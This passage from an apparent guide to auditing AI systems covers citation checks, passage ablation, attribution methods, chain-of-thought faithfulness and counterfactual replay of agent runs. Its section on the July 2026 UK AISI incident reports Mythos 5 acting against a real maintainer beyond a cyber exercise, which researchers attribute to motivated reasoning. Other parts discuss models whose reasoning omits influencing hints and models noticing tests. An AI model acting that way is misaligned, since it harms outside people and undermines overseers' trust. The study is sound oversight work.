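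The study gives auditors an easy check, which is to look in the trace for a call that opened the cited page. If there isn't one, the page could have influenced the answer only through the short extract in the search results. Luna answered 53.6% of its searches from these extracts, without opening a page. In one case, it endorsed an outdated claim about who ran PayPal and cited an old article on the company's site that it had never opened. Across the tests with saved results, 6.4% of answers had a contradicted citation when the model opened no page, compared with 2.3% when it cited a page it had opened.

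### Removing a passage

Ablation tests influence directly. The auditor removes a passage from the drafting model's input and measures how much less likely the original answer becomes. Let $R$ be the recorded answer, $Q$ the question and $C$ the full set of passages. The effect of passage $i$ is

$$\Delta_i = P(R \mid C, Q) - P(R \mid C \text{ without } i, Q).$$

The auditor can compute the probability of the recorded answer without generating new text, by feeding the answer to the model and multiplying the probabilities it gives each token. Any long answer has a tiny probability, so it is better to test one statement, such as "the policy does not cover this". Removing the passages one at a time is called leave-one-out. *Jevidence* (2026), which presents a method for explaining models that choose between fixed options, notes in its comparison of techniques that leave-one-out takes $m+1$ runs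 for $m$ passages.

If the provider returns only text, the auditor has to sample many answers with and without the passage and count the denials. The auditor would need about 3,800 runs of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the probability of a denial from 0.90 to 0.88, but only a handful to detect a fall to 0.10.

### Two passages with the same fact

Suppose the drafting model received both clause 14 and a summary leaflet that repeats the exclusion. In this invented example, the auditor measures the probability of the original denial with each combination:

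| Passages in the input | Probability of the denial |
|---|---|
| Clause 14 and the leaflet | 0.90 |
| Clause 14 only | 0.88 |
| Leaflet only | 0.88 |
| Neither | 0.10 |

Removing either passage alone lowers the probability of a denial by only 0.02, so an auditor who tested only single removals would conclude that neither passage mattered. Removing both lowers it by 0.80, because the denial depended on the exclusion and either copy of it was enough.

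Real documents often state the same fact in more than one place. *One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) examined two collections of questions about long documents with charts and tables. In the main sample from one collection, 19.5% of the questions relied on a fact that the document also stated outside the place marked as its source. This was especially common in questions about financial reports (14 of 26) and rare in those about tutorial slides. Claude made the original annotations, and two human reviewers who checked a sample found that it had missed some copies.

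The researchers then masked the marked source and asked again. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol had correctly answered 32 questions for which the marked source had copies. With only that source masked, 94% of those answers stayed correct. With every known copy masked as well, 53% stayed correct. The three other models showed similar drops between the two tests, of 46 to 56 percentage points, though on fewer than 30 questions each. The answers that stayed correct with every known copy masked could have come from the models' training, from an inference or from a copy that nobody had found.

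An auditor should therefore group the passages by the fact they state and remove each group as a whole. Software can do some of the searching. When Yuan and colleagues masked the copies of a fact that software had found, they closed 78% of the gap between the results of masking one place and masking all the known ones.

Removing a group of passages that state the same fact shows whether the answer depended on that fact, but not which copy the model used. That may not matter much to the insurer, because it would have to correct both the clause and the leaflet.

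An answer can also depend on a combination of passages that don't repeat each other. *CUE-R* (Jain and Vedam, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B and GPT-5.2 on questions that require facts from more than one passage. Removing two supporting passages together harmed the answers far more than removing either one alone.

Replacing a passage with one on the same topic that didn't help answer the question also reduced accuracy substantially. Replacement is a useful second test for an auditor because it keeps the input at a similar length. Adding a second copy of a passage usually left the answer unchanged but could alter the model's stated confidence.

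### ContextCite

Testing every combination of passages quickly becomes impractical, since ten passages have 1,024 combinations. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, test a random selection instead and fit a simple model to the results:

1. Split the input into $d$ sources, usually sentences.
2. Draw random subsets, keeping each source with probability one half. Write $v_i = 1$ if source $i$ stays and $v_i = 0$ if it goes.
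3. For each subset, calculate the probability $f(v)$ of the original answer and convert it to log-odds, $g(v) = \ln\frac{f(v)}{1-f(v)}$.
4. Find the weights that best predict the log-odds from the sources present.

The fitted model is

$$\hat g(v) = b + \sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i v_i,$$

and the method chooses $b$ and $w$ to minimise

$$\sum_{j=1}^{n} \left(g(v^{(j)}) - \hat g(v^{(j)})\right)^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{d} |w_i|,$$

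where $v^{(1)}, \dots, v^{(n)}$ are the subsets. Each weight $w_i$ estimates how much source $i$ raises the log-odds of the answer. The second term, whose strength $\lambda$ sets, pushes most weights to zero. This suits the problem because a statement usually depends on only a few sources. Log-odds can take any value, whereas a straight-line model of probabilities could predict values below 0 or above 1.

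In one example, 32 subsets of a 98-sentence input were enough, while leave-one-out would have required 98 removals. The researchers estimate that attributing an answer this way takes 32 times as much computation as generating it, although the runs can happen in parallel and be reused for every other statement in the answer. When they planted malicious instructions in the input, ContextCite ranked those instructions as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

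In the leaflet example, the log-odds are 2.20 with both passages, 1.99 with one and −2.20 with neither. Fitting the four combinations without the penalty gives each passage a weight of about 2.20, so ContextCite would flag both passages, whereas leave-one-out flags neither.

But a sum of weights can't represent "either one is enough". The fitted model predicts probabilities of 0.96, 0.73 and 0.23, but the real ones are 0.90, 0.88 and 0.10. The error grows with the number of copies. With five copies, each would get a weight of only about 0.27, because it matters only in the rare subsets that lack the other four. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect the method to work poorly in such cases and suggest checking the fitted model against a few subsets that weren't used to fit it.

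They also describe cases in which the weights could mislead an auditor even without copies:

- A statement may follow from an earlier one. If an answer gives a man's year of birth and then his age, the age may get no source, because the model worked it out from its own previous sentence.
- Removing a sentence can change the meaning of the next one. If the sentence that introduces Charlie goes, the "he" that follows may now refer to John.
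- A passage may support a statement that the model already knew, in which case the weight will be close to zero.

### Newer attribution methods

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, avoid repeating the removals for every answer. Their method, AT2, uses attention weights, which reflect how strongly a model draws on each earlier token as it writes. A model has many attention heads, each with its own weights, and some are much better guides to influence than others. AT2 learns from a training set of removals how far to rely on each head. The score of source $i$ is then

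$$s_i = \sum_{\ell,h} \theta_{\ell h}\, a_{\ell h}(i),$$

where $a_{\ell h}(i)$ is the attention that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ gives the source and $\theta_{\ell h}$ is the learned reliance on that head. It performed about as well as methods that use many removals per answer, at a fraction of the cost. The auditor needs access to the model's internals, though.

Deleting text is a safer way to test its influence than blocking attention to it, which can fail on newer model designs. According to *Jevidence*, blocking attention to a token doesn't work in the linear-attention layers of Qwen models, so the token can still influence the output.

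In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) estimate all the leave-one-out results together, with a mathematical guarantee. The number of model evaluations needed for a permitted error $\varepsilon$ is proportional to $\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}/\varepsilon$ and doesn't depend on the length of the input. The guarantee holds if the model responds smoothly enough as parts of the input fade out. They found signs of this smoothness in a model with one billion parameters, the only size they report testing. Better leave-one-out estimates still don't reveal the influence of duplicated passages, since the true leave-one-out value for each copy is close to zero.

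*Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) presents RISE, a method designed to handle copies by crediting a passage only for what the rest of the input can't supply. Because Clause 14 and the leaflet repeat each other, both would get little credit under leave-one-out or RISE, while ContextCite would give each a share. Raw attention weights tend to give copies too much credit. An auditor who reports an attribution score should say which method produced it, since a low score from one method and a high score from another can both be right.

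*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for closed models that return only text. A separate network, trained on the model's past prompts and answers, estimates which sentences of a prompt influenced a given sentence of the output, without calling the model again. These estimates are predictions from general patterns, so the auditor should use them to choose which passages to remove, then test the predictions by removing those passages.

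### Facts the model already knew

A low attribution score can mean that a passage was irrelevant or that the model would have given the same answer from memory. In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) tested whether scores can distinguish these cases. They trained three open models further on a set of cybersecurity documents and compared attribution scores before and after. Scores from ContextCite and two other methods based on the probability of the answer fell after the models had learned the material. When they used the scores to guess whether a passage's content was already in the model, the best of four methods was right 52% of the time, against 50% for chance.

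They treat the lower scores as a failure because the passage still supports the answer. But for an auditor who wants to know what produced the answer, a low score is correct, since removing the passage wouldn't have changed the answer. It would still be a mistake to call the passage irrelevant or drop it from the evidence.

Two further runs can usually distinguish the cases. In one, the auditor asks the question with no passages. If the model still denies cover, it didn't need clause 14. In the other, the auditor changes the fact in the passage, for example so that clause 14 excludes only crossings of under an hour. If the answer changes to match, the model was using the clause, even though it might have reached its original answer without it.

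### Replacing a tool's result

An auditor can test data from a tool in the same way. Suppose the insurer has put the amendment into the drafting model's input and the assistant still denies cover. The amendment applies only to policies renewed after it took effect, and the auditor suspects that the model isn't using the renewal date from the database. The auditor restores the run to the point just after the database call, changes the date from March to January and changes nothing else. A January renewal comes before the amendment took effect, so the correct answer is now a denial.

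In this invented test, the assistant denies cover in 18 of 20 runs with the March date and 19 of 20 with the January date. The date has little or no effect, even if the reply cites the policy record. If the model had used the date properly, it would have confirmed cover in the March runs.

The replacement has to be a value that should change the answer, because a switch from March to April wouldn't reveal anything. The auditor should also check whether the original value appears elsewhere in the input. If the employee mentioned the March renewal in the conversation, the model could have relied on that and ignored the altered record. Both sets of runs should use saved results so that the test doesn't call the live database.

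*Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) uses this design to study how agents cope with unreliable tools. It keeps the prompts, available actions and step limits the same and changes only the text that tool calls return.

*Counterfactual Evaluation Reveals Hidden Capability Profiles in Clinical LLMs and Agents* (2026) applied the idea to medicine by altering a patient's chart, which the agents could read only through a tool. Six models called the tool between 7.0 and 8.3 times per case on average and retrieved the same information. But the best of them scored only 0.273 out of 1 on the study's measure of how well answers responded to the changes. Five of the models scored higher with the tool than when given the whole chart, while GPT-5.4 stayed at 0.050.

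### Whether written reasoning is faithful

Many models write out a chain of thought, a series of steps in ordinary language, before giving an answer. This text can mislead an auditor if the answer does not depend on the steps, or if the steps leave out something that influenced the answer.

Researchers test whether an answer depends on the stated reasoning by editing that reasoning and letting the model finish. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier experiments on Claude models in which researchers cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes and paraphrased it. If an auditor inserts a mistake at a step that should be decisive and the answer doesn't change, the answer probably didn't depend on that step. AT2 can test open models with less computation, because it can score each sentence of the reasoning for its influence on the final answer.

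*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 paper from Anthropic, tested whether models' stated reasoning leaves out information that influenced their answers. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to one answer, such as a remark from the user or an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the reasoning mentioned it. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%.

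At a rate of 25%, silence is weak evidence. Suppose an auditor thinks there is an even chance that a note in the customer's file influenced the ferry answer, and the reasoning doesn't mention the note. If a model never mentions a note that had no influence, the chance that this one had some is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.75}{0.5 \times 0.75 + 0.5 \times 1} \approx 0.43.$$

The missing mention has lowered the auditor's estimate only from 50% to 43%.

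Models also omit their real reasons when no hint has been planted. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for contradictions in models' answers to ordinary questions. For example, a model might answer yes both when asked whether one river is longer than another and when asked the reverse, giving a plausible argument each time. At least one of those arguments can't be the real reason for the answer. Models trained to reason at length did better than others but still produced some unfaithful reasoning.

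These results come from models that have since been replaced, and developers still publish too little to show how much has changed. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI report some, but their methods differ, and Google DeepMind doesn't report them systematically in its frontier safety reports. Mayne and colleagues, an outside group, have evaluated 18 frontier models, which allows comparison across developers.

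Even a good score might not apply to the ferry question. *Lie to Me* notes that faithfulness depends on the task and the structure of the reasoning as well as the model. It also distinguishes faithfulness from monitorability, which is how much an observer can learn from the reasoning. A model may appear faithful but still be hard to monitor because it leaves out key factors.

### Summaries and written rationales

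A provider may keep the full reasoning private and return only a summary. The auditor then sees a summary of what is itself only the model's account of how it reached the answer. If the summary doesn't mention the amendment, the auditor can't tell from the summary whether the reasoning left it out or it was cut to save space. A summary can also make hesitant or muddled reasoning look orderly, particularly if a second model wrote it.

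When a provider shows only a summary of the model's reasoning, the auditor should record that it is a summary and ask which model wrote it. The number of reasoning tokens, if the provider reports it, gives a rough idea of how much is missing. For example, a four-sentence summary of 6,000 tokens can't be complete. The auditor can't edit hidden reasoning, so can't run the tests that cut it short or insert mistakes. The auditor can still test the effect of changing the retrieved passages or tool results, because those tests need only the input and the answer.

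A router or an agent may also log a written reason for a decision. Suppose the insurer's log contains the line "Sent to the small model because this is a routine policy question". If a language model made the choice, this reason is also generated text and may omit what influenced the choice. If a scoring formula made the choice and a language model wrote the sentence afterwards, the sentence is a guess about the formula. The auditor should then ask for the scores and the threshold.

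*Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be consistent with themselves, describes testing such a reason by changing the factor given as decisive and checking whether the model's behaviour changes as the reason implies. The auditor could rewrite the ferry question so that it clearly isn't routine, for instance by adding a dispute between two insurers. If the router still sends the request to the small model, the stated reason is doubtful.

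The auditor should also change something that the stated reason doesn't mention. If adding two irrelevant sentences sends the original question to the large model in 18 of 20 runs, the length of the request affects the routing, whatever reason was logged. Agents' stated reasons need testing too. An agent that skipped a second search because "the first results were sufficient" should search again when the auditor replaces those results with useless ones.

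### What reasoning text is good for

An auditor can still use written reasoning to decide what to test. Suppose the ferry assistant's reasoning includes the line "The passages mention only the exclusion in clause 14". The auditor can check this against the assembled input in a minute. If the amendment is missing from the input, the auditor can look for a fault before the drafting step. If it is there, the auditor can test how the model used it. Without the reasoning, the auditor might have tried dozens of removals first.

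An auditor can also learn more from a model's admission of an influence than from its failure to mention one. If a model writes "the note in the file says to refuse ferry claims, so I will refuse", the auditor has a specific influence to remove and may have found a problem that nobody suspected. There is also some evidence against deliberate concealment. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* cites work by Yueh-Han and colleagues which, according to its title, found that reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought.

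Written reasoning is most likely to show how a model reached its answer when the model can't do the task without writing out the steps. In the hint experiments, a model could adopt the suggested answer without writing about the hint. In a calculation with several stages, however, the model may have to write down each result to use it in the next stage. The auditor can test whether the model needs the written steps by running the task with reasoning switched off, if the service allows it. If the answers become much worse, the model probably used those steps to reach its answers.

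Suppose the policy pays £60 per traveller for each day of delay, less a £50 excess, and two customers waited three days. They should get £310, but the assistant offers £130. Its reasoning contains the line "one traveller, three days: £180". The auditor changes that line to "two travellers, three days: £360" and has the model continue from there several times. If the offer becomes £310 in nearly every run, and stays at £130 when the line is unchanged, the mistake in that line caused the wrong offer.

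## Replaying a run to find the step that caused the outcome

In the delay-claim example, the auditor changed one line of a model's reasoning and let the model continue. Counterfactual replay does the same with a whole system. The auditor restores the run at one step, changes one thing there and reruns every later step. In the ferry case, the auditor can use replay to test whether the search, the drafting model or the editor caused the outcome, as long as the restored run behaves like the original.

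### A run as states, actions and observations

Shah models a run as a chain of states, actions and observations that ends in an outcome:

$$s_1 \to a_1 \to o_1 \to s_2 \to a_2 \to o_2 \to \cdots \to y.$$

The state $s_k$ is all the information the agent has when it chooses what to do at step $k$, including its instructions, the tool descriptions and the full message history. The action $a_k$ is what the agent does, such as calling a tool, and the observation $o_k$ is the result it gets back. The outcome $y$ is a score between 0 and 1, computed by a function the auditor supplies. For the ferry question, $y$ could be 1 if the answer denies cover and 0 otherwise.

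The agent draws each action from a probability distribution, $a_k \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s_k)$, where the policy $\pi$ is the model with its settings. The same state can therefore lead to different actions. Shah's software, Causal Agent Replay, was released in June 2026 and has five ways to change a step:

- *Resample* lets the same model decide again from the same state.
- *Action* forces a particular choice, such as a search query that includes the word "ferry".
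- *Observation* replaces a tool's result, for instance by adding the amendment to the retrieved passages.
- *Context* edits the history that the model reads.
- *Policy* switches to a different model from that step onwards.

After the change, the agent makes all its later decisions again. The software repeats this many times and reports the share of bad outcomes with a confidence interval. Shah recommends scoring outcomes with a fixed rule where possible, because a language model acting as judge adds noise.

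### Redrawing one step at a time

When the auditor resamples a step, the model generates a new output from the same input. If bad outcomes become less common, the original outcome depended partly on which output the model happened to generate.

But redrawing an early step also redraws every later one. Suppose the drafting model misreads the customer's renewal date in about half of its attempts, and no other step matters. The auditor redraws each of four steps twenty times, with these invented results:

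| Step redrawn | Steps that run again | Denials in 20 runs | Fall from the original denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query rewriting | All four | 11 | 45 points |
| Policy lookup | Lookup, drafting, editing | 9 | 55 points |
| Drafting | Drafting, editing | 10 | 50 points |
| Editing | Editing | 20 | 0 points |

Redrawing the query rewriting step has about as large an effect as redrawing the drafting step, because it gives the drafting model another chance to read the date. We therefore can't locate the cause from the size of the effect. Shah instead picks the latest step whose confidence interval excludes zero, which he calls the point of commitment. In the table this is drafting, where the interval runs from about 30 to 70 points. Once the draft exists, redrawing the editing step no longer corrects the answer.

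This rule finds the last point at which a new decision could have helped, which may come after the origin step. The step it selects also depends on the number of reruns. Suppose the editor catches the mistake one time in twenty. Twenty reruns would probably be too few to detect this, so the rule would select drafting. A thousand would be enough, and the rule would select editing. An auditor should fix the number of reruns in advance and report the effect of every step, as well as which step the rule selects.

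Resampling also can't expose a step that goes wrong the same way every time. If the rewriting model always drops the word "ferry", or the code always keeps only the top eight passages and the amendment ranks ninth, resampling repeats the mistake. In these cases the auditor has to force a different action or replace an observation. In the example at the start of the audit, adding the amendment to the drafting model's input made denials much rarer, but resampling the draft without it would have changed very little.

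### A failure that needs two errors

Suppose the ferry answer goes wrong only if the search query misses the amendment and the editor also deletes a warning to check for recent changes. In this invented case, each error occurs in 30% of redraws, independently of the other. Let $v(S)$ be the probability of a wrong answer when the auditor holds the steps in $S$ at their recorded choices and redraws the rest:

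| Steps held at their recorded choices | Probability of a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| Both | 1.00 |
| Query only | 0.30 |
| Editor only | 0.30 |
| Neither | 0.09 |

The two recorded errors together raise the probability from 0.09 to 1, so their contributions should add up to 0.91. If the auditor tests each step while holding the other at its recorded error, each appears to contribute 0.70, and the total of 1.40 is too high. If the auditor redraws the other step throughout, each appears to contribute 0.21, and the total of 0.42 is too low. The point-of-commitment rule would name only the editor, because the editor is the later step.

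The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result, averages a step's contribution over every order in which the steps could be added. With two steps there are two orders, so the query's share is

$$\phi_{\text{query}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(0.30 - 0.09) + (1.00 - 0.30)\big] = 0.455.$$

The editor's share is the same, and the two add up to 0.91. The shares measure each error's effect on the probability of failure, not which error was easier to avoid.

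Shah checked the software on a synthetic three-step model whose outcome was bad only if two particular steps both failed. The estimated shares were 0.44, 0.45 and about 0. Their total was 0.909, against an exact value of 0.91. In a second synthetic model, where the middle of three steps decided the outcome, the point-of-commitment rule picked the right step. These checks show that the estimators work when the causes are known and simple. Shah reports no test on real agent failures with independently established causes.

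Real runs are harder to replay than the synthetic ones because the editor's recorded output is the whole answer. If the auditor held that text fixed, the replay would produce a denial however good the new draft was, and the audit would attribute the outcome entirely to the editor. The auditor has to hold the editor's decision fixed instead, by deleting the warning from each new draft.

As with passages, the number of combinations doubles with each added step, so Causal Agent Replay samples random orders of the steps instead of testing every combination. It estimates each probability afresh, because reusing an earlier estimate would make the results look more certain than they are.

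### Methods that test a correction

Other methods write a correction and check whether it repairs the run. They differ in how much of the run they actually execute.

*CausalFlow* has a model write three small corrections for each step of a failed run. A step counts as responsible if any of the three turns failure into success. On one benchmark, a set of Python programming problems, the software ran the corrected version. On the other three (school mathematics, hard web questions and medical browsing), a model predicted whether the corrected run would have succeeded. The paper reports repairs for 555 of 1,299 failures overall, but 354 of those repairs (64%) rest on predictions. An auditor should treat a predicted outcome as another opinion about the log. The paper also lists 523 passes and 488 failures for the programming benchmark, a total of 1,011, although the benchmark has 947 problems.

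Accepting one success in three attempts is a lenient test when outcomes vary between runs. If plain reruns repair 6.90% of failures, as in the dataset mentioned earlier, three attempts would repair about 19% by chance. The model that writes the corrections is also told that the run failed, so it could insert the right answer into a step that was already correct.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, execute much more. Their method is for systems in which one agent, the orchestrator, directs others:

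1. Split the failed session into separate attempts, starting a new one wherever the system made a new plan.
2. Have a model suggest the faulty step in each attempt.
3. Edit the plan or the orchestrator's instruction at that step.
4. Restore a saved checkpoint and run the system three times from there.

The suggestion counts as validated if at least two of the three runs succeed. It counts as refuted if the agents carried out the edit in at least two runs and still made little or no progress. Across 234 edited attempts at web research tasks, 21% of the suggestions were validated, 20% refuted and 7% partly validated. The other 53% were inconclusive, often because the agents couldn't do what the edit asked. In one case, the web-browsing agent had instructions to jump to the bottom of a page but no tool to do it. After the researchers added that tool and improved PDF handling, the method solved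 three cases that had been inconclusive.

A refuted suggestion can still be part of the cause. If either of two errors is enough to produce a failure, as with clause 14 and the leaflet that repeated it, the run will still fail when only one is corrected. Ma and colleagues also found that several edits could each repair the same failure, so a validated suggestion may not be the only explanation.

The researchers also couldn't replay the published Who&When logs, which contained the agents' messages but not the saved state needed to restore a run. They ran the tasks again and saved checkpoints. An insurer with a complete text log of the ferry request could be unable to replay it for the same reason.

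REFLECT, another 2026 method, inserts a repair message into a recorded conversation and runs the agent again. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe two useful controls for it. One inserts a placebo message to check whether any interruption would have helped, and the other inserts a repair at the wrong step. But the repaired runs used a temperature of 0 and the controls used 0.2, so temperature could explain part of any difference in results.

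| Method | What it changes | What it executes |
|---|---|---|
| Causal Agent Replay | A choice, a tool result, the history or the model | The same agent, many times, with mock tools |
| CausalFlow | One step, using a model-written correction | The corrected run if an executor exists, otherwise a prediction |
| DoVer | The plan or the orchestrator's instruction | The whole system from a checkpoint, three times |
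| REFLECT | The conversation, by adding a repair message | The agent from a recorded conversation |

### Why a rerun may not match the original

The rerun may differ from the original even if the auditor changes nothing. Sampling is the most obvious reason, but setting the temperature to 0 doesn't remove all the variation. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains why hosted models' outputs still vary when the models always choose the most likely token.

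Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But if the computer adds the two 4s first, it then adds 8 to 1,000 and gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

A model server processes requests from several users together in a batch. As LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains, the size of the batch affects how the software splits and orders its sums. The insurer's request can therefore get slightly different scores depending on how many other people are using the service. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), Thinking Machines identified this varying load as the main reason nearly all model services are nondeterministic. The problem affects ordinary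 processors as well as graphics chips.

When two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards can then change too. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that batch size and the number and version of graphics chips could all change responses significantly. Reasoning models were especially sensitive, because an early rounding difference could lead to a different chain of thought.

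Thinking Machines solved this by rewriting the calculations so that the batch size no longer affects their order. This makes the model slower. In one test, a task took 42 seconds instead of 26, according to a summary on OpenAI's developer forum also titled *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. The model-serving program SGLang added a deterministic mode based on this work in September 2025.

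Exact repetition is therefore possible for an operator that runs its own model, but a customer of a hosted service can't count on it. On a system they controlled, Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that all 34 repeated model calls matched exactly. When they sent identical requests with the same seed to a hosted model, none of four comparable pairs matched. Four pairs is a very small sample, and the service may have ignored the seed. Even so, the insurer should assume that a hosted drafting model won't reproduce its output exactly.

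The rest of the system can change too. The insurer may have rebuilt its search index since the ferry question, and the customer's policy record may have new entries. Liu and Li (2026) point out in *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* that when a run involves hidden state or irreversible operations, an auditor needs snapshots of the environment and random seeds, which a text history can't supply.

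### Snapshots that agreed with each other but not with the live run

A snapshot can also be incomplete without anyone noticing. The usual check is to restore it several times and see whether the copies match, but Pakhomov and Nijkamp showed in November 2026 that this check can pass when the replay is wrong.

In the test environment, tool calls sometimes fail at random. The program decides whether a call fails by taking the next number from a random sequence, and a seed determines the whole sequence. The snapshot didn't include the program's position in the sequence, so each restored copy started again from the first number, even though the live run could already have used some of the numbers.

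The researchers took snapshots at 24 points and restored five copies of each. They did this with tools that failed 5% of the time and again with tools that failed 20% of the time:

| Comparison | 5% failure rate | 20% failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Restored copies disagreed with one another | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Restored copies differed from the live run | 9 of 24 | 20 of 24 |
| Differed from the live run after restoring the stream's position | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

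The copies agreed because they all made the same mistake. Comparing them with the live run exposed it. Comparing them with a run rebuilt by repeating the recorded steps from the beginning would also have exposed it, since the rebuilt run matched the live run in all 24 cases.

In this test, a fixed program that knew the correct actions, rather than a language model, chose every step and retried failed calls up to ten times. Using a fixed program made it possible to trace the differences to the snapshot, but the test can't show whether a different pattern of tool failures would have changed a model's behaviour. The final result never differed between runs, because the program kept retrying until it succeeded. An auditor who compared only final answers would have concluded that the replay was perfect.

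They found another fault in a second environment. Restoring a copy of the database files had no effect because the program was still using a version held in memory. The program raised no error, and only a comparison of the database contents revealed the problem. If this happened at the insurer, the auditor could restore the old policy record and unknowingly test the current one.

### A measured agreement rate

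Pakhomov and Nijkamp therefore want every replay study to report a "replay certificate", the measured rate at which restored runs agree with a separately executed reference. Investigators should set the required rate in advance and measure the actual rate without editing the runs. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, none of the four methods in the earlier table comes with such a figure. Causal Agent Replay includes a measure of how often replayed actions match, but Shah's paper gives no number for it.

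The demand for an unedited replay is reasonable because, without one, edited replays can mislead in either direction. Suppose the auditor restores the ferry run with the current index by mistake. That index now contains the amendment, so the assistant confirms cover whatever the auditor changes, and every edit looks like a successful repair. Running the restored system with no edit would reveal the error.

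To measure agreement on new requests, the insurer could save a snapshot partway through fifty of them, let each finish normally, then restore the snapshots and feed in the recorded model outputs. The search results, database results and assembled inputs should match the originals exactly. The insurer could then let the models write freely and check whether the restored runs reach the right answer about as often as live ones. Fifty perfect matches would not rule out rare faults. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found 24 matches out of 24, but note that a standard calculation would still allow a true disagreement rate as high as 14%.

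### Replaying the July 2026 incident at UK AISI

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has used replay to investigate an incident. In July 2026 it gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise on a simulated network, with internet access switched on. The model acted against a real software maintainer who had no part in the exercise, and described this person as simulated. Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). No real-world harm resulted, according to AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026).

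The transcript suggested that the model acted as it did because it lacked good evidence that the maintainer was real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this explanation by changing the evidence. They summarised the transcript up to just before a decisive step, using the compaction process from the original exercise. They then added up to 16 pieces of information to the summary, each stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise or that the internet was real.

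The model received each edited summary in two sets of runs. In one, it resumed its task for up to 50 turns. In the other, it was asked directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise. With about four additions to the summary, the model said more often than not that continuing would be harmful and out of scope. But when it resumed the task, it continued just as often as before. Even with all 16 additions, it continued in every observed run.

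If a lack of information had caused the behaviour, adding the information should have reduced it, so the replays are good evidence against that explanation. A direct prohibition had a much larger effect. When the researchers also added a section telling the model not to proceed, it continued in only 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be from about 4% to 30%.

But the researchers changed what the model read, not how it reasoned. In some resumed runs, it still described the maintainer as simulated despite the new information. The test therefore can't show what the model would have done if it had accepted that the maintainer was real. The model answered direct questions in separate runs, so its answers don't show what it was relying on while it worked.

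Järviniemi and colleagues think the model engaged in a form of motivated reasoning, favouring conclusions that let it continue the task. When they asked it whether the maintainer was real, all the arguments they classed as clearly invalid supported the answer "simulated". Random mistakes would probably have supported both answers. But they acknowledge that their evidence about the underlying cause is indirect, because they lack details of how Anthropic trained the model.

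The replay also differed from the original run in ways that could affect the outcome. A summary replaced the full history, and software without internet access made up realistic tool results. A model that detects this may behave differently, so the researchers left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of these comparisons. In a related set of simulated tests, GPT-6 Astra's output described the tool results as fabricated in 89% of runs, compared with less than 10% for Mythos 5.

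Another model, Opus 5.5, never continued in the replays. But it reasoned more often that it might be in an alignment test, so the replays can't show how it would have behaved in the original exercise. An auditor who replays an agent's run should count similar remarks in its reasoning, separately for edited and unedited runs.

### Side effects

A replay repeats actions as well as decisions. If the ferry assistant can add notes to a customer's file, twenty replays could add twenty notes. An agent with email access could send a real customer twenty messages. Shah's software doesn't handle real tools with side effects.

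The safest replacement for a live tool is its recorded result, but a replay often needs results that nobody recorded. If the auditor changes a search query, for example, the recorded passages are no longer the right response. In the hosted-model test by Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 52 of 56 repeated calls had already departed from the recorded path. Recorded results are therefore most useful up to the step the auditor changes.

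After that step, the auditor can connect the agent to private copies of the database and the old index. The copies give realistic results for new calls, and the auditor can reset them after each run. For an outside service that the insurer can't copy, a model can write plausible results, as in the UK AISI investigation. Those results are invented, so the auditor should check whether the conclusion depends on them.

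An auditor who edits the history may have to change the environment to match. Suppose the assistant saved a wrong renewal date to the customer's file early in the run. If the auditor corrects the date in the conversation but not in the file, the assistant may read the wrong date again later. The replay then tests only the effect of changing the conversation. To find the full effect of the original error, the auditor has to restore the run to a point before the assistant saved the date, or correct the date in both places.

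### The cost of replay

The time needed for replay depends on how many steps the auditor tests and how many runs each test needs. For the four model-driven steps in the ferry system, redrawing each one twenty times needs 80 runs. Estimating a probability for every combination of the four needs 16 sets of twenty, or 320 runs. At 4.2 seconds each, those 320 runs would take about 22 minutes one after another. For an agent that works for an hour, 320 full runs would take more than 13 days, although many could run in parallel.

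It therefore makes sense to read the trace first and replay only the steps most likely to have caused the outcome. Ma and colleagues do this by having a model suggest a fault in each attempt. Language models often pick the wrong step when they read logs, but a wrong suggestion does less damage if the auditor can disprove it with a replay. The auditor can also start with a coarse test, such as adding the amendment to the drafting model's input. If that doesn't reduce the denials, there is little point in testing every stage of the search.

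### Exact or statistical replay

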